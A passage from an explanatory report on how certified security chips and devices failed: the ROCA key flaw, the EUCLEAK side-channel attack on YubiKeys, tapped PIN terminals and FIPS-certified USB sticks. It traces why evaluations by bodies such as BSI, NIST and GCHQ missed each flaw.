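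The researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017 and told the public on 16 October. Between those dates, on 5 September, BSI renewed the certificate again, according to sec-certs. The product name in BSI (2017) still listed v1.02.013 as the only RSA version. Infineon says it developed the fix in close cooperation with the German certifying body, but the certificate's date and title don't show whether BSI knew of the flaw when it signed.

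BSI (2018) certified the same chip at EAL6+ with either v1.02.013 or v2.07.003 of the library. BSI (2024) still lists v1.02.013 beside two newer versions, but that certificate may not cover the old version's key generation. A product name doesn't show which of a library's functions are certified, and the old version's encryption and signing functions were not at fault.

Infineon and Schubert give different accounts of what the evaluation covered before 2017. Infineon says that BSI certified Fast Prime as part of the library, and that nobody knew of a mathematical weakness or discovered one during certification. Schubert argues that the security of the Fast Prime method was never evaluated, even if the function lay inside the target of evaluation. In his view, a Common Criteria certificate confirms that the vendor implemented a function securely, but not that the function is a sound idea.

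Schubert's direct evidence is thin. He looked at one Infineon certificate as an example and wasn't sure it was for the affected chip. Its target of evaluation included the random number generator, but he found no mention of a check on primes, though he allowed that one might appear elsewhere. His account and Infineon's may still both be right. A laboratory could have checked that the code did what the design required and resisted side-channel and fault attacks without asking whether the design produced enough different primes. It makes little difference to a buyer whether the evaluators overlooked the question or considered it outside their job.

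Bernstein and Lange asked whether BSI had never requested a justification for the algorithm or whether it had accepted a flawed one from Infineon. They report that the journalist Hanno Böck had apparently asked BSI questions and received no answer.

Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon provided the library only as compiled code, even for certification. This would be surprising at EAL5+, where evaluators are supposed to search the source code. Nemec and colleagues may be describing what Infineon delivered to card makers rather than what the laboratory received.

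But an evaluator with a working card could have noticed that something was wrong without the source code, by generating 20 keys and dividing each *N* by 11. If every remainder was 1 or 10, the odds against that happening by chance would have been about 100 trillion to one. Looking for such a pattern was not a standard check, so the evaluators would have had to think of it. Some of the same researchers published evidence in 2016 that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random, more than a year before BSI's 2017 renewal.

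Nemec and colleagues blame secrecy as well as the evaluators' methods. They argue that awarding points for secret design documents favours "security by obscurity" and delays the discovery of flaws until many more devices are in use. The secrecy provided no protection against ROCA, since the researchers worked out the design from the keys. Bernstein and Lange, starting from the October announcement, then had the main ideas of the attack within a day and working software within a week.

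The chips' tamper resistance may even have spread the flaw. Card makers didn't have to use Infineon's library, and some wrote their own functions for the same hardware. But according to Nemec and colleagues, one attraction of the library was its built-in protection against side-channel and fault attacks.

### Which keys were vulnerable?

Nemec and colleagues ran their test on every large collection of public keys they could find, and on smaller samples where no collection existed.

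| Where the keys came from | Sample | Vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estonian identity cards | 130,152 citizens | 71,417 (55%) |
| Estonian e-resident cards | 4,414 holders | 4,414 (100%) |
| Estonian mobile identity | 30,471 users | 0 |
| Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), security chips in PCs | 41 laptops | 10 (24%) |
| Keys for PGP, a system for encrypting and signing email | 9 million keys | 2,892 |
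| GitHub developers' login keys | 4.7 million keys | 447 |
| Payment cards | 13 cards | 0 |

The flaw affected only keys that a device had generated with Fast Prime. Six of the 13 payment cards contained Infineon chips, but none had a vulnerable key. An Infineon spokesperson told eeNews Europe, in *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability*, that only a very small proportion of products using its chips relied on the function. Infineon is one of the three largest makers of such chips, so even a small proportion can amount to tens of millions of devices. The same team's disclosure page, *ROCA* (2017), reports that they had found about 760,000 vulnerable keys.

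The consequences depended on what the key was used for. Someone who broke a developer's key could publish malicious code in that developer's name. Nemec and colleagues also describe, but didn't test, how a thief could decrypt a stolen laptop's disk if the laptop had a vulnerable TPM and used one common configuration of Microsoft's BitLocker. Infineon says that the TPM's permanent identity key was safe because the factory generates it without Fast Prime.

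Many of the vulnerable PGP keys probably came from the YubiKey 4, and 436 of them had labels mentioning it. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2017-01* (2017) attributed the problem to Infineon's library and listed the older YubiKey NEO as unaffected. Yubico had already recommended that PGP users generate their keys on a computer and copy them to the token, so they would have a backup. Customers who followed this advice avoided the flaw, which affected keys generated on the certified chip.

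One remedy for the breakable keys was to generate keys in OpenSSL on an ordinary computer and import them into the chip, because for this one task free software was safer than a certified secure element. The chip still protected the imported keys against physical theft, and the researchers knew of no weakness in how the chips used keys generated elsewhere.

### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents, deal with the government online and vote. The cards' French certificate, ANSSI-CC-2013/55, covers a card platform on Infineon chips. Anyone can look up a citizen's public key in a national directory. This allowed the researchers to test so many keys, and an attacker could have used it to choose targets.

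Janovsky and colleagues reconstructed how Estonia missed an early warning. On 20 June 2017, an Austrian e-health provider that used vulnerable cards issued an incident report under the EU's rules on electronic identification, which went to every member state. The report mentioned a weakness in an "asymmetric crypto library" that affected the generation of RSA keys. It named two card products, neither of which Estonia used, and the company that had assembled them, but it didn't name Infineon. The Estonian government learned of its problem only at the beginning of September, shortly before municipal elections with online voting.

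The public certificates could have revealed the connection, but only to someone who knew that the products shared a library. The certificates of the two Austrian products refer to two certificates for Infineon's M7892 chip, as do more than a hundred others. Estonia's does not, because its cards used a different certified chip with the same library. To find Estonia's cards, an analyst would have had to search for every chip that contained the library.

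The official vulnerability record was also a poor guide to which products were affected. It gave the exact library version, but it described the problem as one with TPMs and listed mostly laptops, although most of Infineon's smart cards had the same flaw. Janovsky and colleagues' software linked 16 certificates directly to the record and found another 119 that refer to those 16. The 119 are unconfirmed, because a certificate can refer to another even if its own product doesn't use the faulty function. A search for the library's version number on the official Common Criteria website found 32 certificates.

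Estonian officials dismissed the risk of large-scale vote fraud because they assumed that breaking one card would cost €80,000, and all 750,000 cards €60 billion. SecurityWeek reports that the €80,000 figure came from an early version of the attack and that the researchers later reduced the cost to $20,000. Bernstein and Lange put the real cost thousands of times below Estonia's estimate and pointed out that a fraudster wouldn't need every card, since even 10 percent could change a result.

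At $20,000 each, breaking the keys on 75,000 cards would cost $1.5 billion and take about 5 million processor-years, so mass fraud before the election was unlikely unless the attacker had a much cheaper method. Individuals were in greater danger, because for $20,000 an attacker could sign contracts in the name of one minister or company director.

Nobody has shown that anyone exploited the flaw. Bernstein and Lange's "best guess" is that serious attackers found it years earlier and quietly used it, but they offer no direct evidence. An attack would have left no trace on the card, because the attacker never touches it. Estonia blocked the vulnerable keys from 3 November 2017.

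Infineon released new firmware for its TPMs, but many smart cards store the library in memory that nobody can change after manufacture, so Schubert expected owners to need new cards. He also warned that an attacker who broke a key years later could still forge a signature and backdate it to before the owner revoked the key.

### Weak randomness in other certified devices

ROCA worked even though the chips' random number generators were sound. In other certified devices, the randomness itself failed.

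Bernstein, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2013), in *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, studied the cards Taiwan issues to its citizens for signing and logging in online. From a public database of about 3 million keys, they recovered the private keys of 184. Of these, 103 shared a prime with another key in the database. Two keys that share a prime are easy to break because the prime is the greatest common divisor of the two public numbers, which a computer can find almost instantly. Properly generated keys should never share a prime, so the repeats showed that some cards were producing far too few random values. The team broke the other 81 keys by applying Coppersmith's method to patterns they saw in the repeated primes.

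The Taiwanese flaw was much rarer than ROCA. The ROCA team attributes it to a manufacturing defect in some of the cards, whereas every chip that used Fast Prime generated weak keys. An evaluation can't easily catch such a defect, because the laboratory tests only a few samples and the defect may arise in a later batch. To keep such a defect from producing weak keys, each card has to check its own random numbers and refuse to generate a key when they look wrong.

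As part of FIPS 140 validation, vendors must publish a security policy that describes how the module works. Janovsky and colleagues report that in 2018 Cohney, Green and Heninger searched these policies by hand for warning signs and found evidence of critically flawed random number generator configurations. Their attacks recovered a generator's internal state, which allows an attacker to predict the numbers it produces next, including any that the device uses as keys.

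It can be hard to tell whether a flaw is accidental or deliberate. Bernstein and Lange note that a vendor could have chosen Infineon's formula on purpose and later claimed it was a mistake. People have the same suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST once standardised. Bernstein and Lange present no evidence that Infineon did this, and the wish for faster key generation is enough to explain the design.

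## How have certified chips leaked their keys under physical attack?

ROCA required no physical access to a card, but AVA_VAN.5 mostly covers attackers who have the chip on a workbench. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security laboratory, published *EUCLEAK*, which describes how to copy keys out of a YubiKey 5 by recording the electromagnetic emissions of its Infineon chip. He estimates that the flaw had been in Infineon's chips for more than 14 years and had gone unnoticed through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

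When the owner of a YubiKey registers it with a website, the chip creates a private key for that site and sends the site the matching public key. At each login, the site sends a challenge and the chip signs it with the private key. Anyone who extracts that key can also sign challenges, which in effect clones the token for that site.

### One random number gives away the private key

The YubiKey signs logins with ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh random number, the nonce, which must stay as secret as the private key. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The chip computes *r* from the nonce by a calculation that anyone can do but nobody can feasibly reverse. It then computes

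*s* = (*h* + *r*·*d*) / *k* mod *N*

Here *h* is a digest of the message, *d* is the private key, *k* is the nonce and *N* is a fixed public number. Dividing by *k* means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by *k* and divided by *N*. An attacker normally knows everything in the formula except *d* and *k*. One equation with two unknowns is no use, but an attacker who learns *k* can rearrange it:

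*d* = (*s*·*k* − *h*) / *r* mod *N*

An attacker who knows the nonce can compute the private key with a little arithmetic, as an example with small numbers shows. Suppose *N* is 101, the private key is 23, the nonce is 40, *h* is 15 and *r* is 7. The inverse of 40 modulo 101 is 48, because 40 × 48 = 1,920, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. The chip multiplies (15 + 7 × 23) by 48 and takes the remainder after dividing by 101, which gives *s* = 65. The attacker computes 65 × 40 − 15 = 2,585, multiplies by 29 (the inverse of 7), and again takes the remainder, which is 23, the private key.

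Attackers who learn a few bits of the nonce behind each of many signatures can recover the private key with lattice reduction, the same family of methods that ROCA used. Roche traces this idea to a 2001 paper by Howgrave-Graham and Smart, so chip designers have known for over two decades that every operation on the nonce needs protection.

### How the inversion leaked

Roche first looked for a weakness in the step that computes *r*, where the chip does most of its computation, and found none. He then noticed that the next step, inverting the nonce, took a different amount of time for each signature.

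Infineon's library computed the inverse with the Extended Euclidean Algorithm, a chain of divisions. The chip divides *N* by the nonce, then the nonce by the remainder, then that remainder by the next one, until the remainder is 0. With *N* = 101 and a nonce of 40, the remainders are 21, 19, 2, 1 and 0. With a nonce of 41, they are 19, 3, 1 and 0, so the chain is one division shorter.

In Roche's recordings, each division appeared as a separate pattern, part of which lasted longer when the two numbers being divided differed more in binary length. Those differences are 1, 1, 0, 3 and 1 bits for the nonce 40, and 1, 1, 3 and 1 bits for 41, so someone who can time each division can tell the two nonces apart. Real nonces have 256 bits and require many more divisions. One that Roche analysed required 156.

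These timings narrowed down the nonce, but a first version of the attack in 2023 still failed. Roche got further by working out how the chip did each division. Infineon used a variant of schoolbook long division that lets the running remainder go negative, and the emissions often showed when it did. He found no published description of the variant, so he reconstructed it from the recordings.

To recover the number from the timings, the attacker guesses its first four bits, calculates how the first few divisions would look, and discards guesses that don't match the recording. The attacker extends the surviving guesses by four more bits and repeats the process. This works because the leading digits of two long numbers largely determine how the first divisions go. On the YubiKey, each successful attack took fewer than 270 million trial calculations, which a computer finished in minutes.

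### Why the 32-bit mask didn't help

Infineon had foreseen an attack on the inversion, so the chip multiplied the nonce by a random number, the mask, before inverting it. It then multiplied the result by the mask again, which cancelled the first multiplication and left the nonce's true inverse.

In the small example, a mask of 3 turns the nonce 40 into 120, which leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 101. The chip inverts 19 to get 16, then multiplies by 3 to get 48, the correct inverse of 40. An attacker who times the inversion learns 19, not 40. If the mask could be any number from 1 to 100, then 19 could have come from any nonce, and the attacker would learn nothing about it.

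But Infineon's masks were only 32 bits long and always odd. If the chip in the example used only the odd masks below 8, the nonce behind the 19 could only be 19, 40, 24 or 46. The attacker can compute *r* for each one and see which matches the signature. The real chip has about two billion possible masks, which an ordinary computer can try one by one. A well-known shortcut reduces the search to about 65,000 steps.

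Because of the shortcut, a 64-bit mask would raise the work only to about four billion steps, so Roche recommended a mask as long as the nonce itself. He suspects that Infineon chose a short mask because generating random numbers is slow on a small chip, though Infineon hasn't confirmed this.

The mask slowed Roche down. His early measurements matched the division chain in general but not the chain for the actual nonce, and he had to work out that the chip was masking the nonce. He got past this by studying signature verification, which uses the same inversion on public numbers. Infineon had left verification unmasked because it involves no secret. That is a reasonable way to save time on a card, but it let Roche observe the inversion without the mask.

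### What the attack cost

Roche could not have learned all this from a YubiKey, which never outputs its private keys and doesn't verify signatures on request. He bought a practice card, the Feitian A22, which anyone could order and program. It contains the M7892 B11, a similar chip from the same Infineon family. Because he could load his own keys onto the card, he could calculate every nonce and compare it with the recording. The M7892 B11's certificates also listed the ROCA library.

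Finding the attack took two years, with long breaks. Roche noticed the leak and worked out the mask in early 2022, shelved the project in mid-2023 after the first version failed, and resumed it in early 2024. He broke the practice card on 21 March 2024 and the YubiKey about two weeks later, on 5 April. Although the YubiKey had a different revision of the chip and a different version of the library, he could interpret its signals using measurements from the practice card.

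The researcher's basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey he used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, although he is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. The equipment fits in a backpack.

He recorded 200 YubiKey signatures in about five minutes. Six of them suited his method, and five of those yielded the private key. The calculations took about a day, most of it spent matching patterns by hand, and he expects automation would cut this to under an hour. He estimates that an attacker would need the token for less than an hour, including the time to open and close it.

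Resealing the token is the least certain part of the attack, because Roche didn't try to restore a case so that the owner wouldn't notice. Two new YubiKey 5C tokens took seconds to minutes to open. A colleague had earlier found the FIPS-certified and wireless versions much harder to open, and his admittedly careless attempts destroyed them. A tough case may therefore protect against an attacker who wants to return the token, though it doesn't stop the chip's emissions.

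A thief must also make a separate recording for each website, and usually needs the owner's password or PIN as well. NinjaLab advises people to keep using affected tokens because they still stop phishing, which is a far more common threat.

*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes a two-week attempt by the security company NCC Group to repeat the measurement in late 2024. The team couldn't get a commercial probe in time, so they made one from thin cable, salvaged copper tube and cheap amplifiers. They captured the inversion and could make out the features that leak the key, but ran out of time before recovering one. The attempt confirms that a homemade probe can pick up the signal, but it doesn't confirm the key recovery. It also suggests that someone without Roche's software would need more than two weeks to recover a key.

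### Scoring EUCLEAK

Scoring EUCLEAK on ENISA's points table can show whether it was within the range of attacks that the certificates covered. The scores below are unofficial estimates based on Roche's figures.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | More than a month | 5 | Less than a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
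| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | Nothing beyond the script | 0 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 devices | 0 | One device | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized | 3 | Specialized | 4 |
| Open samples | Practice card on public sale | 0 | Not counted | – |
| Total | | 13 | | 9 |

The total is 22. A chip needs 25 to pass AVA_VAN.4 and 31 to pass AVA_VAN.5, so on this estimate EUCLEAK would have ruled out both.

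Several of these choices are debatable. If the cheaper oscilloscope is enough, the equipment counts as standard and the total drops to 18. Based on NCC Group's experience, an evaluator might instead decide that repeating the attack takes an expert up to a month, which would raise the total to 27. An evaluator could also add one point for a search that lasted over four months and two for needing experts in several fields. With all three increases, the total would be 30, one point short of the AVA_VAN.5 threshold.

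EUCLEAK was therefore within reach of the attacker that AVA_VAN.5 describes, and it refutes the claim that the chips could withstand that attacker when they ran Infineon's ECDSA code. The case against the AVA_VAN.4 certificates on Infineon's TPMs is weaker, because an evaluator who accepted the higher estimates could rate the attack above 25 points, and because Roche saw the same kind of division chain in a TPM but didn't complete a key recovery there.

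The YubiKey's FIPS 140 certificates probably made no side-channel claim for EUCLEAK to contradict.

The figure of 80 evaluations is a better indication of how long the flaw lasted than of how many people looked for it. Roche counted 77 certificates across four generations of chips, plus 27 smaller updates. One laboratory, TÜViT, carried out all the evaluations. Many were renewals, in which a laboratory can reuse earlier results, as TÜViT did for a TPM in 2024. The chips therefore didn't go through 80 independent searches for flaws.

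### Was it a new kind of attack?

A certifying body could still defend the certificates by arguing that nobody knew of the attack when it issued them. BSI (2024) writes in a certification report that a certificate confirms a product's assurance "at the date of certification", and that products need to be reassessed as attack methods evolve.

Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this form of the Euclidean algorithm. Earlier attacks had targeted a variant that works on binary digits. He quotes a 2020 paper by other researchers who considered this form safe, to the best of their knowledge, in the software library LibreSSL.

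But the warning signs were familiar. The time an operation on a secret took varied from one signature to the next, and designers had known since at least 2001 that small leaks about nonces could expose a key. Infineon had masked the inversion, so it evidently considered it sensitive. Before 2024, researchers had also attacked how three other certified products handled nonces.

The closest parallel is NinjaLab's 2021 attack on Google's Titan security key. The token's chip came from NXP's older P5x family of secure elements. NinjaLab again used a programmable practice card, recorded the chip's emissions during ECDSA signatures, and recovered a private key. Roche reports that the attack took about 10 hours with the token and 6 hours of calculation. Repeating either attack would probably score the same 3 points in ENISA's table, since both can fit within a day. The difference in time might matter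 to an owner, who is much less likely to notice a token missing for less than an hour than one missing for ten.

In 2019, researchers at Masaryk University announced Minerva, an attack that recovered a private key from a certified smart card using only timing measurements, with no recording of the chip's emissions. The card took slightly less time to sign when the nonce was short, so the researchers timed about 2,100 signatures and combined the small leaks with lattice reduction to recover the key. The chip's certified toolbox, its library of cryptographic functions, offered both fast functions without side-channel protection and slower protected ones, and the card's software probably used the fast ones. If so, the toolbox may have met its certificate's claims even though the card leaked.

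TPM-Fail, also from 2019, extended the problem to PCs. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues showed that signing time varied with the nonce in both a certified TPM from STMicroelectronics and a firmware TPM from Intel. Software on the same computer could measure this variation and recover the key. The researchers could also recover the Intel TPM's key over a fast network. TPM-Fail needs no laboratory equipment, so it is a more practical threat than EUCLEAK to a computer that an attacker can reach only through software.

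By early 2021, evaluators of any certified chip that signed with ECDSA had good reason to check every step that touched the nonce for uneven timing. Yet between 2021 and 2023, BSI issued 13 certificates for a newer line of Infineon TPMs that ran the flawed code. Novelty may excuse the certificates from the early 2010s, but it is a much less convincing excuse for these.

### Patches and new certificates

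Roche warned Infineon, Yubico, Feitian and the French and German authorities on 19 April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the change in firmware 5.7 on 6 May. Roche checked new tokens and saw no sign of the leak. *Yubikey cloning attack*, from the German IT news site heise online, reports that owners of older tokens can't install the update and that Yubico decided case by case whether to replace them. Early customer accounts suggested that it was turning individuals down. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), also lists versions of the YubiHSM 2, Yubico's small hardware security module, before 2.4.0.

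Infineon told Roche in July 2024 that it had a working patch, which lengthens the mask to the full size of the nonce. It offered him a patched TPM to test, but he declined because he couldn't verify the change without the source code. He left the verification to the evaluation laboratory, which has access to the code.

The patch doesn't reach every chip. Roche (2025), in a talk also titled *EUCLEAK*, lists new library versions for Infineon's three newer generations of chips but none for the oldest, which includes the chip in the YubiKey. Owners of most products with Infineon chips can't update the library, though PC makers can distribute new firmware for the TPMs.

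On 3 July 2024, two months before the flaw became public, BSI issued a new certificate for one of the oldest chips. It still covered the hardware but excluded all the cryptographic libraries, including the flawed code. In October, BSI certified the first of three TPMs with patched software, and it confirmed to heise online (*EUCLEAK*) that the updates fixed this vulnerability. That reply also settled whether the TPMs had been vulnerable, which Roche had left open because he never completed the attack on one. BSI's public page for the first of these certificates describes the new version only as "including optimizations and bugfixes" (BSI, 2024), so a buyer who read only that page would not learn that the previous version had a flaw in its signing code.

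The German health system went further. Its doctors and other health professionals use a smart card to identify themselves and sign documents, and some of these cards, made by Idemia, contained affected Infineon chips. Gematik, the agency that approves the cards, revoked their approval in January 2025, and the providers began exchanging them, according to heise online's *Digital Health*. The case also shows how hard it is to guess which products are affected, because Roche had named Idemia among the large card makers that usually write their own cryptographic code instead of using Infineon's.

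BSI told heise online that no German identity cards or passports combined an Infineon chip with Infineon's library. Roche lists other countries' passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars as other possible cases, but he didn't test any of them.

Some newer certificates still list the old code. The product name on one Dutch certificate, as reproduced by sec-certs, includes three versions of the library as options. According to Roche's list, 3.03.003 and 3.04.001 are affected and 3.05.002 is the replacement. The certificate file dates from 2 September 2024, the day before Roche published, according to sec-certs. In his 2025 slides, Roche labeled nine certificates issued since he reported the flaw "Vulnerable ECC Library". As with ROCA, a version number in a product name doesn't prove that the certificate covers the faulty function. But a card maker who sees all three versions under one AVA_VAN.5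 certificate can't tell from the name that two of them are unsafe for signing.

In 2026, BSI certified another of the affected Infineon chip families at AVA_VAN.5 under the EU's new certification scheme, with TÜViT again as the laboratory (BSI, 2026). Some researchers who work on these attacks also still recommend certified chips. In *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks*, Oberhansl, Schink and colleagues (2025), a team that includes BSI staff, recovered ECDSA secrets from a smartphone's ordinary processor and concluded that every phone should have an independently certified secure element.

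## Which certified products were broken through parts the evaluation left out?

EUCLEAK exploited code that the evaluators were supposed to test. Other attackers have bypassed the protected part of a certified product by reading a secret on its way in, or have sent the product a command it should have refused. Vendors and certifying bodies often respond that the flaw lay outside what was certified. That is only partly right for bank PIN terminals and encrypted USB sticks, because the written requirements covered the attacks.

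### PIN terminals and the card's data line

In the chip card system British banks used in 2008, a shop's terminal took the customer's PIN and passed it to the card's chip, which checked it. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, found that they could record PINs and card details from two of the most common British terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme.

Both terminals had passed an evaluation for Visa, which required a terminal to meet at least one of four criteria. Either defeating the tamper detection had to cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or planting a PIN-recording device had to set off an alarm, take more than ten hours, or cost more than $25,000. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation against a Common Criteria protection profile from APACS, the British banks' trade association. That profile required the terminal to resist the addition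 of "any PIN tapping device" to the terminal or its card reader.

The Ingenico and Dione terminals both protected their cryptographic keys fairly well. Opening the Ingenico's case releases a switch that raises an alarm. One layer of its circuit board is a dense mesh that detects drilling from behind, and the processor sits in a solid compound wrapped in another mesh. The Dione has fewer sensors, but its keypad and processor share one solid block, which makes it harder to record keystrokes.

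Neither terminal protected the line between it and the customer's card. To save money, British banks had issued cards that couldn't decrypt a PIN, so the terminal sent the PIN to the card unencrypted. The card also sent the terminal a copy of the data on its magnetic stripe. Anyone who could read the line could make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and use it with the PIN to withdraw cash abroad, or at some British cash machines.

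The Ingenico has a compartment for optional expansion cards at the back, and the customer can't see into it. From there, the researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a gap in the plastic and reached the card's data signal at a 1 mm hole in the circuit board. This left no marks on the outside, and the compartment has room for a small recorder. The Dione has no such compartment, so they drilled a 0.8 mm hole in the back and inserted a 4 cm needle into a connector.

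Attaching either tap takes minutes with practice. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bought their terminals online for under $20 each, and in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* they estimate that the equipment for recording and analysing transactions costs a couple of hundred pounds. They also tapped a terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme, with the owner's consent, and obtained a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the tamper detection.

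The APACS profile included the card reader, but the terminals' sensors mainly guarded the keys. Drimer and colleagues conclude that neither terminal met any of the four alternatives in Visa's requirements, so neither should have been approved under them.

The standard may have been unrealistic. The researchers describe a second attack, which they had not built, in which a criminal slides a thin, flexible circuit into the card slot, between the card and the reader's contacts. The circuit would transmit the data to a nearby receiver. They couldn't think of a good defence inside the terminal, and they suspect that no cheap, compact terminal could meet either set of requirements.

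Banks could have solved more of the problem outside the terminal by issuing cards that can decrypt a PIN, which would have cost perhaps $1 more each across 70 million accounts. Those cards would still have needed careful configuration. Each card gives the terminal a list of the ways of checking the PIN that it supports, and on 8 of the 15 cards the researchers examined, that list had no digital signature. A device on the line could alter an unsigned list and make the terminal send the PIN unencrypted.

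An evaluator who looked only at the terminal could not have known how the whole card system worked. The system's core specifications run to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing and 810 from Visa, and individual banks keep some of their choices confidential. A person who helped design a similar terminal told the researchers that each component met or exceeded good industry practice, but the designers had received no guidance on how their component fitted into the security of the whole system.

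### Who had certified the terminal?

The researchers sent a draft to the companies and authorities in November 2007. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the terminals in service. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. But criminals were already tampering with terminals. Shell had withdrawn chip terminals from its British fuel stations in 2006 after one such fraud. In two criminal cases under way in 2008, prosecutors accused defendants of stealing eight-figure sums. Ingenico and Visa did not answer the researchers' questions.

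GCHQ, the intelligence agency that acted as Britain's Common Criteria certifying body, said that the Ingenico terminal had been "evaluated" under the Common Criteria but not "certified". A laboratory had tested the terminal against a Common Criteria profile, but no government body had reviewed the work. APACS had issued the approval itself, based on a secret report, and refused to name the laboratory. GCHQ told the researchers that it did not object to anyone calling a product "Common Criteria Evaluated".

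Few people outside the industry would notice the difference between the two words. One of the researchers had seen banks' expert witnesses cite a terminal's "certified" status in a court case. Patel also treats the terminal as a standard example of a certified product that failed. Visa and APACS did approve it, but no Common Criteria body ever certified it. The terminal's failure is therefore evidence against industry approvals that borrow the Common Criteria's methods and name, but only indirect evidence against the government scheme.

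### USB sticks that opened to a fixed message

In December 2009, the German security company SySS published a way to read encrypted USB sticks without the password. IEEE Spectrum lists affected models from SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure*, all the affected models held FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificates. The sticks encrypted their contents in hardware with AES, a standard cipher that SySS did not need to break.

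*FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) describes encrypted USB sticks that left the password check to a Windows program. An encrypted stick has to check the password itself, because a thief can plug it into any computer and run any program there. After accepting a password, the Windows program sent the same string of characters to every stick of that type, whatever the password was. Anyone who knew the string could open all of those sticks.

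Official vulnerability records give similar accounts. Tenable's *CVE-2010-0225* describes the SanDisk string as a fixed 256-bit key that gives access to the contents. MITRE's *CVE-2010-0227* (2010) attributes the flaw in another of the FIPS-certified ranges to checking passwords on the computer instead of in the stick, which let an attacker gain access with a modified program. According to *Programmed Insecurity*, by Deeg, Eichelmann and Schreiber (2011) of SySS, finding the flaw took skill in analysing software, but exploiting it took a few mouse clicks.

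NIST first said that the fault appeared to lie in "the software authorizing decryption, rather than the cryptographic module", as quoted in Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010). It added that it was considering whether to change its certification process. Verbatim also said the problem affected only the application on the computer. Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates, and Kingston recalled its affected USB drives.

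NIST's explanation is hard to accept in full. The stick decrypted its data when the Windows program sent it a string that proved nothing about the user. FIPS 140 Level 2 requires a module to check the operator's role, and a string that every copy of the program sends can't establish that role. A thief could also send the string without the vendor's program, so updating only the program would not have protected a stolen stick, and the stick itself had to be changed to reject the old string.

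The validation may still have followed the rules. If the vendor's documents presented the string as the operator's credential, a tester could have confirmed that the stick unlocked only when it received the string. To catch the flaw, the tester would also have had to ask who else could know the string.

### SanDisk's second certificate

SanDisk's stick also held a Common Criteria certificate, which Australia's certifying body issued on 28 September 2009, less than three months before SySS published its attack. The certificate is at EAL2, with an added procedure for handling reported flaws. The Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program's *Certification Report* (2009) identifies the certified product by part numbers that include CZ32, one of the models on IEEE Spectrum's list.

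The report describes a different login from the one SySS found. It says the computer sends the password to the stick, which compares it with a stored reference and locks after too many wrong attempts. If SySS's description applies to the certified firmware, the report was wrong about the product's main protection. Unlike NIST, the Australian authority could not have answered that the flaw was outside its certificate, because the certificate stated that the stick itself checked the password.

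The report also suggests how the laboratory, stratsec, could have missed this. To test the stick's commands directly, the evaluators needed a software kit from the developer. No kit for this stick was publicly available, so they used an older one, and because of hardware differences they "were unable to exercise login and logout related functions". They could still have tested the login through SanDisk's own program, but the password check would have appeared sound, because a correct password would have opened the stick and a wrong one would not. Comparing the messages that the program sent after two logins with different passwords would probably have revealed the flaw.

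Patel describes a similar problem in US evaluations of network products. An evaluator can easily test how a device responds to incoming connections, but connections the device starts itself are much harder to test, and some evaluators had to copy test tools onto the device. The testing is therefore thinnest where the product gives the evaluator least access, but the certificate shows the same pass for every requirement. The Australian report does better than most here because it at least mentions the gap.

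The laboratory nevertheless concluded that the stick would resist an attacker with basic attack potential. The certifying body's advice to buyers dealt mainly with physical tampering. It told them to order the sticks in sealed cartons of 20 and, if a stick had been out of their possession for long, to open the casing and check the epoxy over the controller for damage. Neither precaution would have helped against SySS's attack, which leaves the casing and the epoxy intact.

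According to sec-certs, the certificate ran until 4 August 2011, more than 19 months after SySS published. The certificate covered only two versions, so a firmware fix would also have taken the stick outside its evaluated configuration.

SySS later found a cruder form of the same mistake in a stick from Trek Technology, though it did not describe the stick as certified. The stick stored the password in a readable area, and a program on the computer fetched it and compared it with what the user typed. The first eight characters were scrambled with a one-byte key stored beside them, and the rest were in plain text. Deeg and colleagues wrote a program that extracted the password and unlocked the stick with one click.

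### A strong casing with weak commands

A device can also leak its keys even when its casing and password check both work. Hardware security modules, such as those that hold banks' master keys, use their keys to carry out commands from other computers. The IBM 4758 was the first to reach FIPS 140 Level 4. Drimer and colleagues describe its casing as a mesh of fine conductors embedded in a compound that looks and reacts chemically much like the conductors, so an attacker can't easily separate the two. They also point to a 2005 survey by Anderson, Bond, Clulow and Skorobogatov on why a module's commands need to be as robust as its casing.

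For example, suppose a hypothetical module holds a secret key, *S*, and a second key, *W*, for making backups. One command encrypts *S* with *W* so that an operator can move it to another module. Another command decrypts ordinary data with *W*. Each command is reasonable by itself, but a dishonest operator could run the first, pass the result to the second as if it were ordinary data, and receive *S* unencrypted. The casing's sensors would not react, because the operator never touched the casing.

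The module can prevent this attack by recording what each key is for and refusing to use a backup key on ordinary data. A tester who checked each command against its description would find that both commands worked correctly, and could miss that this rule was absent. Patel finds the same weakness in US Common Criteria testing. The prescribed tests check requirements one at a time, and the vulnerability survey isn't designed to explore how requirements interact, so nobody is clearly responsible for testing combinations.

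### Assumptions that remove the attacker

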